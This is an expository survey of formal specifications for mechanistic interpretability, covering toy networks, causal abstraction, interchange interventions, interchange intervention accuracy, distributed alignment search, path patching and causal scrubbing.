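# Formal specifications of the problems that mechanistic interpretability tries to solve

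## What a specification of an interpretability problem contains

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and an automatic training procedure sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. People design this procedure but not the resulting computation, so nobody knows in advance how it works. Researchers record the network's intermediate numbers, overwrite some of them, and try to describe what the network is doing in terms a person can follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of this work to the "Circuits" research programme of 2020 and lists detecting deception, which tests of outputs alone can miss, as one hoped-for use.

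Researchers have developed many methods for mechanistic interpretability but have done much less to state the problem those methods are supposed to solve.

### Problems and methods

Sorting is a standard example of the difference between a problem and a method for solving it. The problem is to take a finite list of numbers and return a list that contains the same numbers, each as often as before, in non-decreasing order. This specification doesn't include a method. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. Both meet the specification, and someone who knew neither algorithm could use it to check their output.

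A specification states what is given, what must be returned, and which answers count as correct, independently of any method for finding them. This lets people prove things about every method at once. For example, any sorting method that works only by comparing pairs of numbers needs, in the worst case, on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons for a list of length $n$. Each clause also rules out wrong answers that the other clauses would allow. If the output didn't have to contain "the same numbers" as the input, a program that prints only zeros would pass, since a list of zeros is in order.

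Interpretability research often has a method without a formal statement of the problem it is meant to solve. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) saw "notable gaps in the formalization and analysis" of the problems that interpretability heuristics attempt to solve. A heuristic is a procedure that often does well but carries no guarantee. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) calls the notion of a mechanistic interpretation "often ad-hoc", and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, still argue that nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations without a formal framework. Adolfi and colleagues also note that current heuristics often give discrepant results. Without a problem statement, it's hard to tell whether one of the heuristics has failed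 or whether they were solving different problems.

### Inside a network

A toy network is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and has one intermediate layer with two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input. On the input (1,0), the activations are 1 and 0, and the output $y$ is 1. On (1,1), they are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. On (0,0), the activations and the output are all 0. So the network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

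Language models use the same ingredients at a vastly larger scale. Most of them are transformers, in which each layer holds attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which is a block of units much like the two above. Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

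$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input text. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can pick out one of them and change it.

Such a change is an intervention, which overwrites some activations during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, and patching gives the component the activation it had on a different input. When the toy network runs on (1,1), ablating $h_2$ by setting it to zero changes the output from 0 to 2. Setting $h_2$ to its mean over the four possible inputs, which is 1/4, gives an output of 1.5 instead. The result therefore depends on the replacement value. Adolfi and colleagues relay the criticism that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice and can mischaracterise what a unit does inside the running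 network.

Informally, a circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that someone proposes is responsible for a behaviour, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the toy network, $h_2$ represents the feature "both inputs are on". In real networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal bearing on it, and they deliberately leave its exact mathematical form open.

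### Known in full and not understood

The three equations above describe a computation completely and exactly, and so does the file that defines a network with billions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that people understand the fewer than 100 lines of code needed to define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect them, nobody can explain how the network uses them to distinguish cats from dogs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can measure and manipulate every atom in a system but still does not understand the system.

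An explanation of a network has to be simpler than the network and still faithful to it, meaning that it matches what the network itself does. A correct description is not enough, because the weights already provide one. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers the view that the full sequence of matrices is already an algorithm, and rejects it because an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it.

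Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained networks have compact descriptions that people can understand. Three rules suffice for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. When they wrote, networks that classify ImageNet photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It concedes that there may be no satisfying description of every trained network, but argues that it seems reasonable to expect some description more compressed than a list of all the network's weights and activity values. Both positions could be right, because a description a thousand times shorter than a list of a billion weights would still contain a million numbers. A shorter description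 also isn't necessarily easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that it is far from obvious that a zip file explains anything better than the file it compresses.

Gauderis and colleagues treat the tension between faithfulness and complexity as a constrained optimisation problem. One way to write such a problem is

$$\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathrm{complexity}(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E, f) \le \varepsilon,$$

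where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of permitted explanations, $D$ a measure of how far an explanation departs from the network, and $\varepsilon$ the departure one is willing to put up with. That looks like a specification. It isn't one yet, because every symbol in it stands for a decision somebody still has to make.

### The four choices

A specification of an interpretability problem has to fix:

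- the network, and the behaviour of it that wants explaining;
- the inputs over which the explanation must hold;
- the language in which explanations are written;
- the test that an explanation must pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar scheme. It pairs the network with a distribution over inputs, which represents the behaviour. It then describes any interpretability method by the questions an explanation must answer about the network, which explanations are allowed, and how error in the answers is measured. The distribution represents both the behaviour and the inputs, but the two are worth specifying separately because claims about the same behaviour can cover a narrow or a wide range of inputs.

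The behaviour to be explained can span many prompts or only one. Barez and colleagues distinguish work on a capability, which a researcher defines with a dataset of prompts that exercise it, from work that traces how the network reached its output on one particular prompt. A researcher must also specify which aspect of the output matters. For the toy network, this could be the exact number $y$ or only whether $y$ exceeds 1/2. For a language model, it could be the most likely next word or the probabilities of all possible next words.

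A specification also has to give the range of inputs on which a circuit must match the network. Suppose someone proposes that $h_1$ alone, with $h_2$ set to zero, is the circuit for XOR in the toy network. This circuit matches the network on (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), but on (1,1) it outputs 2 where the network outputs 0. The proposal is correct only if the range excludes (1,1), and a test set that omitted (1,1) would not reveal the mismatch. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it has to match the network on a finite set of known inputs, and global if it has to match on all possible inputs.

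In language models, the omitted case can differ from an included one by only a synonym. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret those entries as features. Ladner and Althoff replaced one content word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the twenty strongest features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For GPT-2, a small older language model, the overlap averaged 0.37 across layers and was 0.27 in the worst layer, which corresponds to eight or nine of the twenty features remaining. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average was 0.13. Overlap was higher for the autoencoders of the other four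 models (Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.78 for a single synonym).

This doesn't by itself convict the autoencoders. The underlying model changed its own prediction of the next word on 21% of the one-word swaps, so some of the change in features may be a correct report of a change in the network. To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff write the range of inputs into the definition. A sparse autoencoder is $\delta$-equivalent to the network on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

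$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

that is, if no coordinate of the rebuilt activation is ever off by more than $\delta$. The set $\mathcal{H}$ is meant to contain the activations for all the synonym substitutions, and not merely for the original sentence. Most evaluations of faithfulness stop at the original sentence.

The language determines what can count as an explanation, such as subgraphs, logic gates, programs, lists of directions or English sentences. If the language has no limits, trivial explanations become possible again. As Adolfi and colleagues point out, the entire network is a trivial circuit for any of its behaviours, so a useful question has to bound the circuit's size or forbid superfluous parts. But size depends on the language. The toy network can be described with eight numbers (its weights and constants),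 a handful of logic gates, or five English words. The specification also has to name the permitted forms before anyone analyses the network, when nobody yet knows what form the answer will take, a difficulty that *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* brings out.

The last part of a specification is the test. The test that requires the least work compares the explanation's outputs with the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement of outputs behavioural faithfulness, and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations. For example, insertion sort and merge sort return the same output for every list, so if a network had learned to sort, comparing outputs could not reveal which of them it used.

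A test that examines a model's internals can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with BERT, a language model, whose weights were set at random so that it had learned nothing. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier on the activations. The classifier predicted whether a review was positive with nontrivial accuracy. The activations do retain information about sentiment, but a test that a random network can pass is poor evidence that a trained network computes sentiment. The paper therefore recommends making the comparison with randomised networks part of the test itself. Specifications can also differ in whether the test returns a yes-or-no verdict or a score. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to causal abstraction, a leading yes-or-no definition,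 because explanations vary in quality and completeness and a binary verdict can't reflect those differences.

### From algorithm to network, and from network to algorithm

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is the algorithm. The "where" is the part of the network that carries it out, together with a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. The paper's example is a network that recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final AND gate confirms that there are four right angles. Besides this algorithm, a complete explanation must specify which units do each job and which activations count as "right angle present".

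A researcher can start with either the algorithm or its location in the network. The "what then where" approach is to guess an algorithm and then search the network for it. For the toy network, one might guess that it computes OR and AND of the two inputs and then outputs "OR but not AND". The hidden units match this guess, since $h_2$ is 1 exactly when AND is true, and $h_1$ is 0 when OR is false and 1 or 2 when OR is true. The algorithm and the network agree at every step on all four inputs. If we then run the network on (1,0) and patch in the value that $h_1$ takes on (1,1), the algorithm predicts an output of 1, because OR is true on both inputs, but the network outputs 2. The guess therefore fails under this intervention, unless the behaviour to be explained is only whether $y$ exceeds 1/2, which is true of both 1 and 2.

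In the "where then what" approach, researchers first isolate a circuit, usually by intervening on individual components, and then work out what it means. Both units of the toy network are needed to handle all four inputs, so the circuit is the whole network. Researchers would then notice that $h_2$ is active only on (1,1) and label it accordingly.

"What then where" depends on someone thinking of the right candidate algorithm, because, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to try. For the other route, which starts by finding a circuit, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the search can be formulated concretely as an optimisation problem (an intractable one in its naive form), whereas interpreting the circuit poses different challenges. The circuit-first route is tested by how often the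 circuit's output matches the network's, and "what then where" by whether the algorithm and the network respond alike to interventions. The two routes therefore address different problems, and an answer to one may well fail as an answer to the other.

Causal abstraction, which comes next, is a theory of the test for people who start from a hypothesised algorithm. Work on circuit finding uses subgraphs as the language and varies the inputs and the test. For any such definition, we can then ask how many explanations pass its test, and how the computation needed to find one depends on the range of inputs and the conditions on the answer. Feature identification concerns the basic vocabulary of the language, and work on shortest descriptions concerns how to measure length in it. The discussion of proofs and estimates returns to the test, with a different standard of success. The choice of behaviour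 depends on what people want interpretability for, which is disputed, and it is covered with the reasons why a complete specification has been hard to give.

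## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network implements an algorithm

The guess that the toy XOR network computes OR and AND matched the network on all four inputs but failed when one activation came from a different input. Causal abstraction is a general theory of this kind of comparison. The comparison requires a network, an algorithm that the network might implement, and a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm correctly describes the network if every intervention in an agreed set has the same effect on the network as the corresponding intervention has on the algorithm.

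The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses to illustrate the theory. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is the truth value of $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. The answer is true exactly when both pairs match or neither does.

### Causal models and interventions

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, the mechanisms fix exactly one value for every variable. $\mathrm{Solve}(M)$ denotes this full list of values in a model $M$.

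The obvious algorithm for hierarchical equality is a causal model $A$ with four input variables and three mechanisms:

$$E_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad E_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [E_1 = E_2],$$

where square brackets stand for the truth value of the statement inside them. A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are its units. The network $N$ below is adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Its inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 6, which stand for six different objects.

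$$u_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad u_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$

$$u_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \qquad u_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3),$$

$$y = \max\bigl(0,\; |(u_1+u_2)-(u_3+u_4)| - 0.99\,(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4)\bigr).$$

The last line incorporates a second layer of four units, which computes the absolute value. The sum $u_1 + u_2$ is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $u_3 + u_4$ is the distance between $x_3$ and $x_4$. An output of 0 means "true" and a positive output means "false". If exactly one distance is zero and the other is $d$, then $y = 0.01d$, which is positive. If both distances are zero, or neither is, then $y = 0$.

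A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants, and $M_i$ denotes model $M$ after intervention $i$. Zero ablation and patching are hard interventions. Feeding in an input is also a hard intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

### Translating between the two models

The definition needs two translations. The map $\tau$ takes a full list of the network's values to a full list of the algorithm's values. The map $\omega$ takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The two models agree if

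$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(A_{\omega(i)}) \qquad \text{for every permitted intervention } i.$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. The equation covers all of the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones.

This condition originated outside neural network research, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues studied when a coarse model and a detailed model can both be causal models of one system, as when physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of by its molecules. Their models include random noise, so they compare probability distributions, whereas the equation above compares single solutions. They call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if some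 $\omega$ makes the two agree. This $\omega$ must also reach every intervention allowed on the coarse model and preserve order: if one intervention extends another by fixing additional variables, its translation must extend the other's.

Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted each other. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can change the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart. A mechanism for heart disease whose only input is total cholesterol can't predict both effects correctly, so the coarse model is not an exact transformation of the detailed one.

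The XOR guess failed for the same reason. It translated both $h_1 = 1$ and $h_1 = 2$ as "OR is true", but the rest of the network treats 1 and 2 differently.

An exact transformation leaves a lot of freedom, since any suitable $\omega$ will do. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, call the notion "arguably too flexible". In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern had already removed much of this freedom by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. An intervention $i$ on the detailed model corresponds to an intervention $j$ on the coarse one when

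$$\tau(\{\text{all settings that agree with } i\}) = \{\text{all settings that agree with } j\}.$$

They call this relation a $\tau$-abstraction, and call it strong if it covers every possible intervention on the coarse model. Their most concrete version, constructive abstraction, divides the detailed model's variables into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, plus a cluster of leftovers that $\tau$ ignores. Each cluster except the leftovers has its own map to the values of its coarse variable, and these maps together make up $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

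Interpretability researchers adopted the version called constructive abstraction. In the equality network, the cluster for $E_1$ is $\{u_1, u_2\}$, for $E_2$ it is $\{u_3, u_4\}$, and for $Z$ it is $\{y\}$. The second layer belongs to no cluster. The map for $E_1$ gives true if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both zero, and false otherwise. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. The alignment here drops the second layer, groups $u_1$ with $u_2$ and $u_3$ with $u_4$, and then merges all non-zero distances into the single value "false".

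### An interchange intervention step by step

The definition still needs a set of permitted interventions. If we permitted every possible setting of the units, even the equality network would fail. Suppose we set $u_1$ to 1000 while $u_4$ is 1 and the other two units are 0. Both pairs are then unequal according to the translation, so the algorithm gives true, but $y$ is about 8, which means false. No input between 1 and 6 can raise $u_1$ above 5, so we learn little from this failure about how the network does its task. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that use values the model actually produces.

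An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while fixing some variables to the values they take on a different input, the source. For example, the base input could be $(a,a,b,c)$ and the source input $(d,e,f,f)$, where the letters $a$ to $f$ stand for the numbers 1 to 6.

1. On the base input, the algorithm has $E_1$ true and $E_2$ false, so its output is false. The network's first-layer activations are $(0,0,0,1)$ and $y = 0.01$, which also means false.
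2. On the source input, $E_1$ is false because $d$ and $e$ differ. The network has $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = 1$.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input again with $E_1$ set to false, its value from the source. Now $E_1$ and $E_2$ are both false, so the output becomes true.
4. Run the network on the base input again with $u_1$ and $u_2$ set to their values from the source. The activations become $(0,1,0,1)$. Both distances are 1, so $y = \max(0,\, 0 - 1.98) = 0$, which means true.

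After the swap, the network and the algorithm give the same answer, which neither gives for the base input or the source input alone. This test is therefore more demanding than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs. If a network had memorised a table of correct answers, we would have no particular reason to expect it to produce the right new answer after the swap.

The swap also detects a wrong alignment. Suppose someone matched $E_1$ to $u_1$ alone. Since $u_1$ is 0 in both runs, swapping in the source's value would change nothing, and the network's output would stay false when the algorithm's becomes true.

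An interchange intervention doesn't require choosing in advance how to translate activations into values of the algorithm's variables, because the source run supplies the value to insert. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a method for locating variables in networks, therefore uses "handles" that specify only where and how to intervene. Geiger and colleagues construct the translation afterwards by recording the cluster's activations on each input and labeling them with the value that the algorithm's variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but get different labels, the abstraction fails. Matching $E_1$ to $u_1$ alone fails this way because $u_1$ is 0 both on $(a,a,b,c)$, where the first pair is equal, and on $(d,e,f,f)$, where it isn't.

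For a small enough task, one can check every case. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for a version with three objects, which has $3^4 = 81$ inputs. These give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two sources, one for each equality. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

Interchange interventions only use values that occur on real inputs, so they can miss some ways of controlling a network. Geiger and colleagues consider activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a network's activations to push its output in some direction. The vector may change a part of the activations that has the same value on every input. An interchange intervention on that part replaces the value with itself, so it never has an effect. Researchers could correctly conclude from this that the part plays no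 role in how the network tells inputs apart, but they wouldn't learn that changing the part could steer the network.

### From a yes-or-no verdict to a score

A trained network rarely satisfies the equation exactly. Researchers therefore usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output equals the algorithm's. For a single variable $E$ matched to a cluster $U$, it is

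$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,\,s}\bigl[\, N(b;\, U \leftarrow U(s)) = A(b;\, E \leftarrow E(s)) \,\bigr],$$

where $b$ is a random base input, $s$ is a random source input, $U(s)$ and $E(s)$ are the values on the source, and the outputs are compared after translation. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA is just the ordinary rate at which the two models' outputs agree.

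The score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose we draw all four numbers in the equality task uniformly from 1 to 6. The correct alignment of $E_1$ with $\{u_1,u_2\}$ scores 100%, the incorrect alignment with $u_1$ alone scores 69%, and a unit connected to nothing scores 72%. The unconnected unit scores this high because most random pairs are unequal, so the source usually has the same value of $E_1$ as the base, and the algorithm's output usually stays the same after the swap. If we make half of the pairs equal, the unconnected unit drops to 50%, while $u_1$ happens to stay at 69%. The same 69% is below the unconnected unit's score in the first case and well above it in the second, so an IIA is hard to interpret without the input distribution and the score of a location that plays no role.

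IIA is one member of a family of measures. Geiger and colleagues define an approximate transformation by three choices: a function $\mathrm{Sim}$ that compares two settings of the algorithm, a probability distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the mean, that combines the comparisons. The result is

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\bigl[\mathrm{Sim}\bigl(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)),\; \mathrm{Solve}(A_{\omega(i)})\bigr)\bigr].$$

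For IIA, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the mean. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead take the largest distance over all interventions. Suppose a coarse model of addition first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. (Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case.) Compared with the true sum rounded down, it is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. Over these 100 pairs, the mean error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. The mean describes typical behaviour, but someone who needs a guarantee, for example on inputs where a mistake would be dangerous, needs the maximum.

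Averaging also hides where an algorithm fails. An IIA of 80% could mean that the algorithm is right about four fifths of the inputs and wrong about the rest, or that it is slightly unreliable on all inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases by testing pairs of inputs and dividing the input space into two regions, one where the algorithm describes the network well and one where it doesn't. They then look for what distinguishes the regions and use it to improve the algorithm.

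This is relevant to a limitation that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out: researchers have to propose an algorithm before they have studied the network, and can only do so for tasks they can specify completely. In a toy logic task, Li and colleagues recovered the algorithm from scratch by applying their procedure repeatedly. That is encouraging, but a logic task has far fewer plausible algorithms than most of what a language model does.

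### Features spread over many units

Constructive abstraction assigns each unit to at most one variable. But units in real networks often respond to several unrelated things, so a variable may correspond to a direction across many units. Two such directions can involve all the same units, in which case no division of the units into clusters separates them.

A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows the problem. It computes AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1, but first rotates the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20°:

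$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the two resulting numbers, and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. If the base input is $(1,0)$ and the source input is $(0,1)$, swapping in the source's value of $x_2$ gives the algorithm two ones, so it outputs 1. Swapping the unit $y_2$ in the network gives the activations $(0.94, 0.94)$, which the output unit turns into a sum of about 1.77, so it outputs 0. But if we first rotate the activations back by 20°, swap the second coordinate, and rotate forward again, the sum is 2 and the network outputs 1, because the network represents $x_2$ along a direction 20° from the $y_2$ axis.

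A hard intervention can't express this swap because it fixes $y_1$ and $y_2$ to constants, which discards their old values, and the swap has to keep part of them. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce a broader operation, the interventional, which takes a model's existing mechanisms and returns new ones. Here the new mechanism computes the activations as usual, rotates them, replaces one coordinate, and rotates the result back.

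Unrestricted interventionals can turn a model into any other model with the same variables, so Geiger and colleagues restrict them to sets that obey two laws of hard interventions. First, if two operations act on different targets, their order makes no difference. Second, if they act on the same target, the later one erases the earlier one. A set of operations that behaves this way under composition is an intervention algebra. For example, overwriting a number's decimal digits obeys both laws. Setting the tens digit and then the units digit gives the same result as the reverse order, and setting the tens digit twice leaves only the second value. Flipping a bit breaks the second law, because two flips restore the original value.

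Geiger and colleagues prove that any such algebra acts exactly like hard interventions on some new set of variables. For the decimal digits, the new variables are the digits themselves. For the rotated network, they are the coordinates after the rotation is undone. The change to new variables has to be invertible, so that it loses no information, and Geiger and colleagues prove that every invertible re-description of this kind is itself an exact transformation. They then propose to define features as variables that one reaches through an invertible re-description and that obey the two laws. This doesn't commit anyone to straight directions in activation space, since the re-description could be curved. (A sparse autoencoder would meet the definition only if it rebuilt the activations perfectly, and in practice none does.)

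### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables $X$, a layer of the network with $n$ activations, and the number $k$ of dimensions that $X$ may occupy. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only an $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the layer's activations without stretching them.

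Each training step uses a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the layer's activations on the two inputs, and let $P$ be the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates of a vector and sets the rest to zero. The distributed interchange intervention replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = Q\,\bigl[(I - P)\,Q^{\top} h_b + P\,Q^{\top} h_s\bigr].$$

So it expresses both sets of activations in the new coordinates, takes the first $k$ from the source and the rest from the base, and converts back. The network continues from $h'$ to an output. Meanwhile, the algorithm runs on the base input with $X$ set to its value on the source. Training adjusts $Q$ to reduce the loss

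$$\ell(Q) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\bigl(N(b;\, h \leftarrow h'),\; A(b;\, X \leftarrow X(s))\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when the network gives high probability to the answer the algorithm reaches. With several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source input. The final score is IIA with distributed swaps.

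For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues also trained a network in the ordinary way. They could not tell from its weights whether it implemented the algorithm, but they used DAS to find a rotation of a hidden layer under which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. According to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that DAS scales to large language models.

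A high score shows that some $k$-dimensional part of the layer acts as the variable should on the tested inputs, in that copying it from one run to another changes the output as the algorithm requires. A probe can't show this, because it is a classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations, and it can succeed even if the network never uses that information.

However, DAS searches for the location that makes the algorithm look best. For a layer with 768 activations, an orthogonal matrix has 294,528 free parameters, so the score should be computed on pairs of inputs that were not used in training. Even if the score is high, another subspace or another algorithm might do just as well. The score also depends on restricting $Q$ to rotations. *Parasite Features* (2026) and other recent work replace $Q$ with an arbitrary invertible function, called an alignment map. A theorem by Sutter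 and colleagues shows that such a map can make any algorithm fit the network, under conditions discussed with the results on uniqueness.

### Path patching and causal scrubbing

Geiger and colleagues argue that many separately developed methods are special cases of causal abstraction. Activation patching is the simplest case because it is another name for an interchange intervention.

Path patching measures how one component, the sender, affects another, the receiver, along a particular route. The researcher first runs the network on the source input and records the sender's value. Next, they run it on the base input with the sender set to that value, while holding other chosen components at their base values so that the effect can't travel through them, and record the receiver's value. Finally, they run the network on the base input again, changing only the receiver, which they set to its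 recorded value. In the theory's terms, this is a recursive interchange intervention, because the value used in the last run comes from a run that was itself modified. Path patching by itself only measures an effect, so testing a hypothesis also requires an algorithm that predicts what the effect should be.

Causal scrubbing also starts from a hypothesis consisting of an algorithm and a matching of the network's components to the algorithm's variables. An interchange intervention gives a variable a new value and checks that the output changes as it should, whereas causal scrubbing replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct. For a component matched to a variable, it takes the replacement activations from a random input on which that variable has the same value. For anything irrelevant under the hypothesis, it takes them from any random input. It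 does this recursively for every connection in the network, and the score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

In the equality network, scrubbing $u_1$ and $u_2$ during a run on $(a,a,b,c)$ could take their values from $(d,d,e,f)$, because the first pair is equal there too. Scrubbing would also have revealed the error in the XOR guess, because OR is true on both $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so scrubbing may swap $h_1$ between them.

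Scrubbing only puts the algorithm's variables in combinations that some real input produces. In the XOR network, no input makes AND true and OR false, so scrubbing does not test that combination. An interchange intervention can test it by running the network on (1,1) with $h_1$ set to its value on (0,0). This is a gap in scrubbing only if the hypothesis is about how the network's parts work separately, since a hypothesis about what the network does on real inputs doesn't need to cover the combination.

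To fit scrubbing into their framework, Geiger and colleagues have to replace the hypothesised algorithm with a model that has only three variables: the input, a switch that records whether scrubbing has taken place, and the output. This is because scrubbing uses the algorithm only to pick source inputs and never intervenes on it. They treat ablation similarly, with a switch that records whether a component is missing, and they acknowledge that an ablation study can establish whether a network uses a concept but not how. These methods are special cases of causal abstraction, but for some of them the abstraction has almost no content, so a good score on it is much less informative than a good score on the full equality algorithm would be.

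### Checking each step of an explanation

The equation that defines causal abstraction compares all of the algorithm's variables, but IIA compares only the outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* objects that IIA therefore doesn't directly check the internal steps of an explanation, and proposes axioms that do. It treats a network $t$ as a sequence of components $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and an explanation $h$ as a readable program with matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. For each step $i$, the analyst supplies an abstraction function $\alpha_i$, which translates activations into the program's terms, and a concretisation function $\gamma_i$, which translates the program's terms back into activations. Both kinds of function come from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs. Causal abstraction has a counterpart of $\alpha$, which is $\tau$, but no counterpart of $\gamma$.

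Write $t_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ components run in order, $t_{<i}$ for those before component $i$, and $t_{>i}$ for those after it. For a random input $x$, each of these equations must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every step:

- Prefix equivalence: $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$. The program, run from the start, reaches the same state as the network.
- Component equivalence: $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))$. One step of the program, started from the network's actual state, gives the network's next state.
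- Prefix replaceability: $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$. Replacing the first $i$ components with the program leaves the output unchanged.
- Component replaceability: $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))))$. Replacing only component $i$ leaves the output unchanged.

The prefix versions do not follow from the component versions because errors can accumulate. If each of twenty steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the program is wrong on every input.

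All four axioms apply to one input at a time. Like causal scrubbing, they test whether certain replacements make no difference, and they never give a variable the value it has on another input. They can therefore supplement interchange interventions but not replace them.

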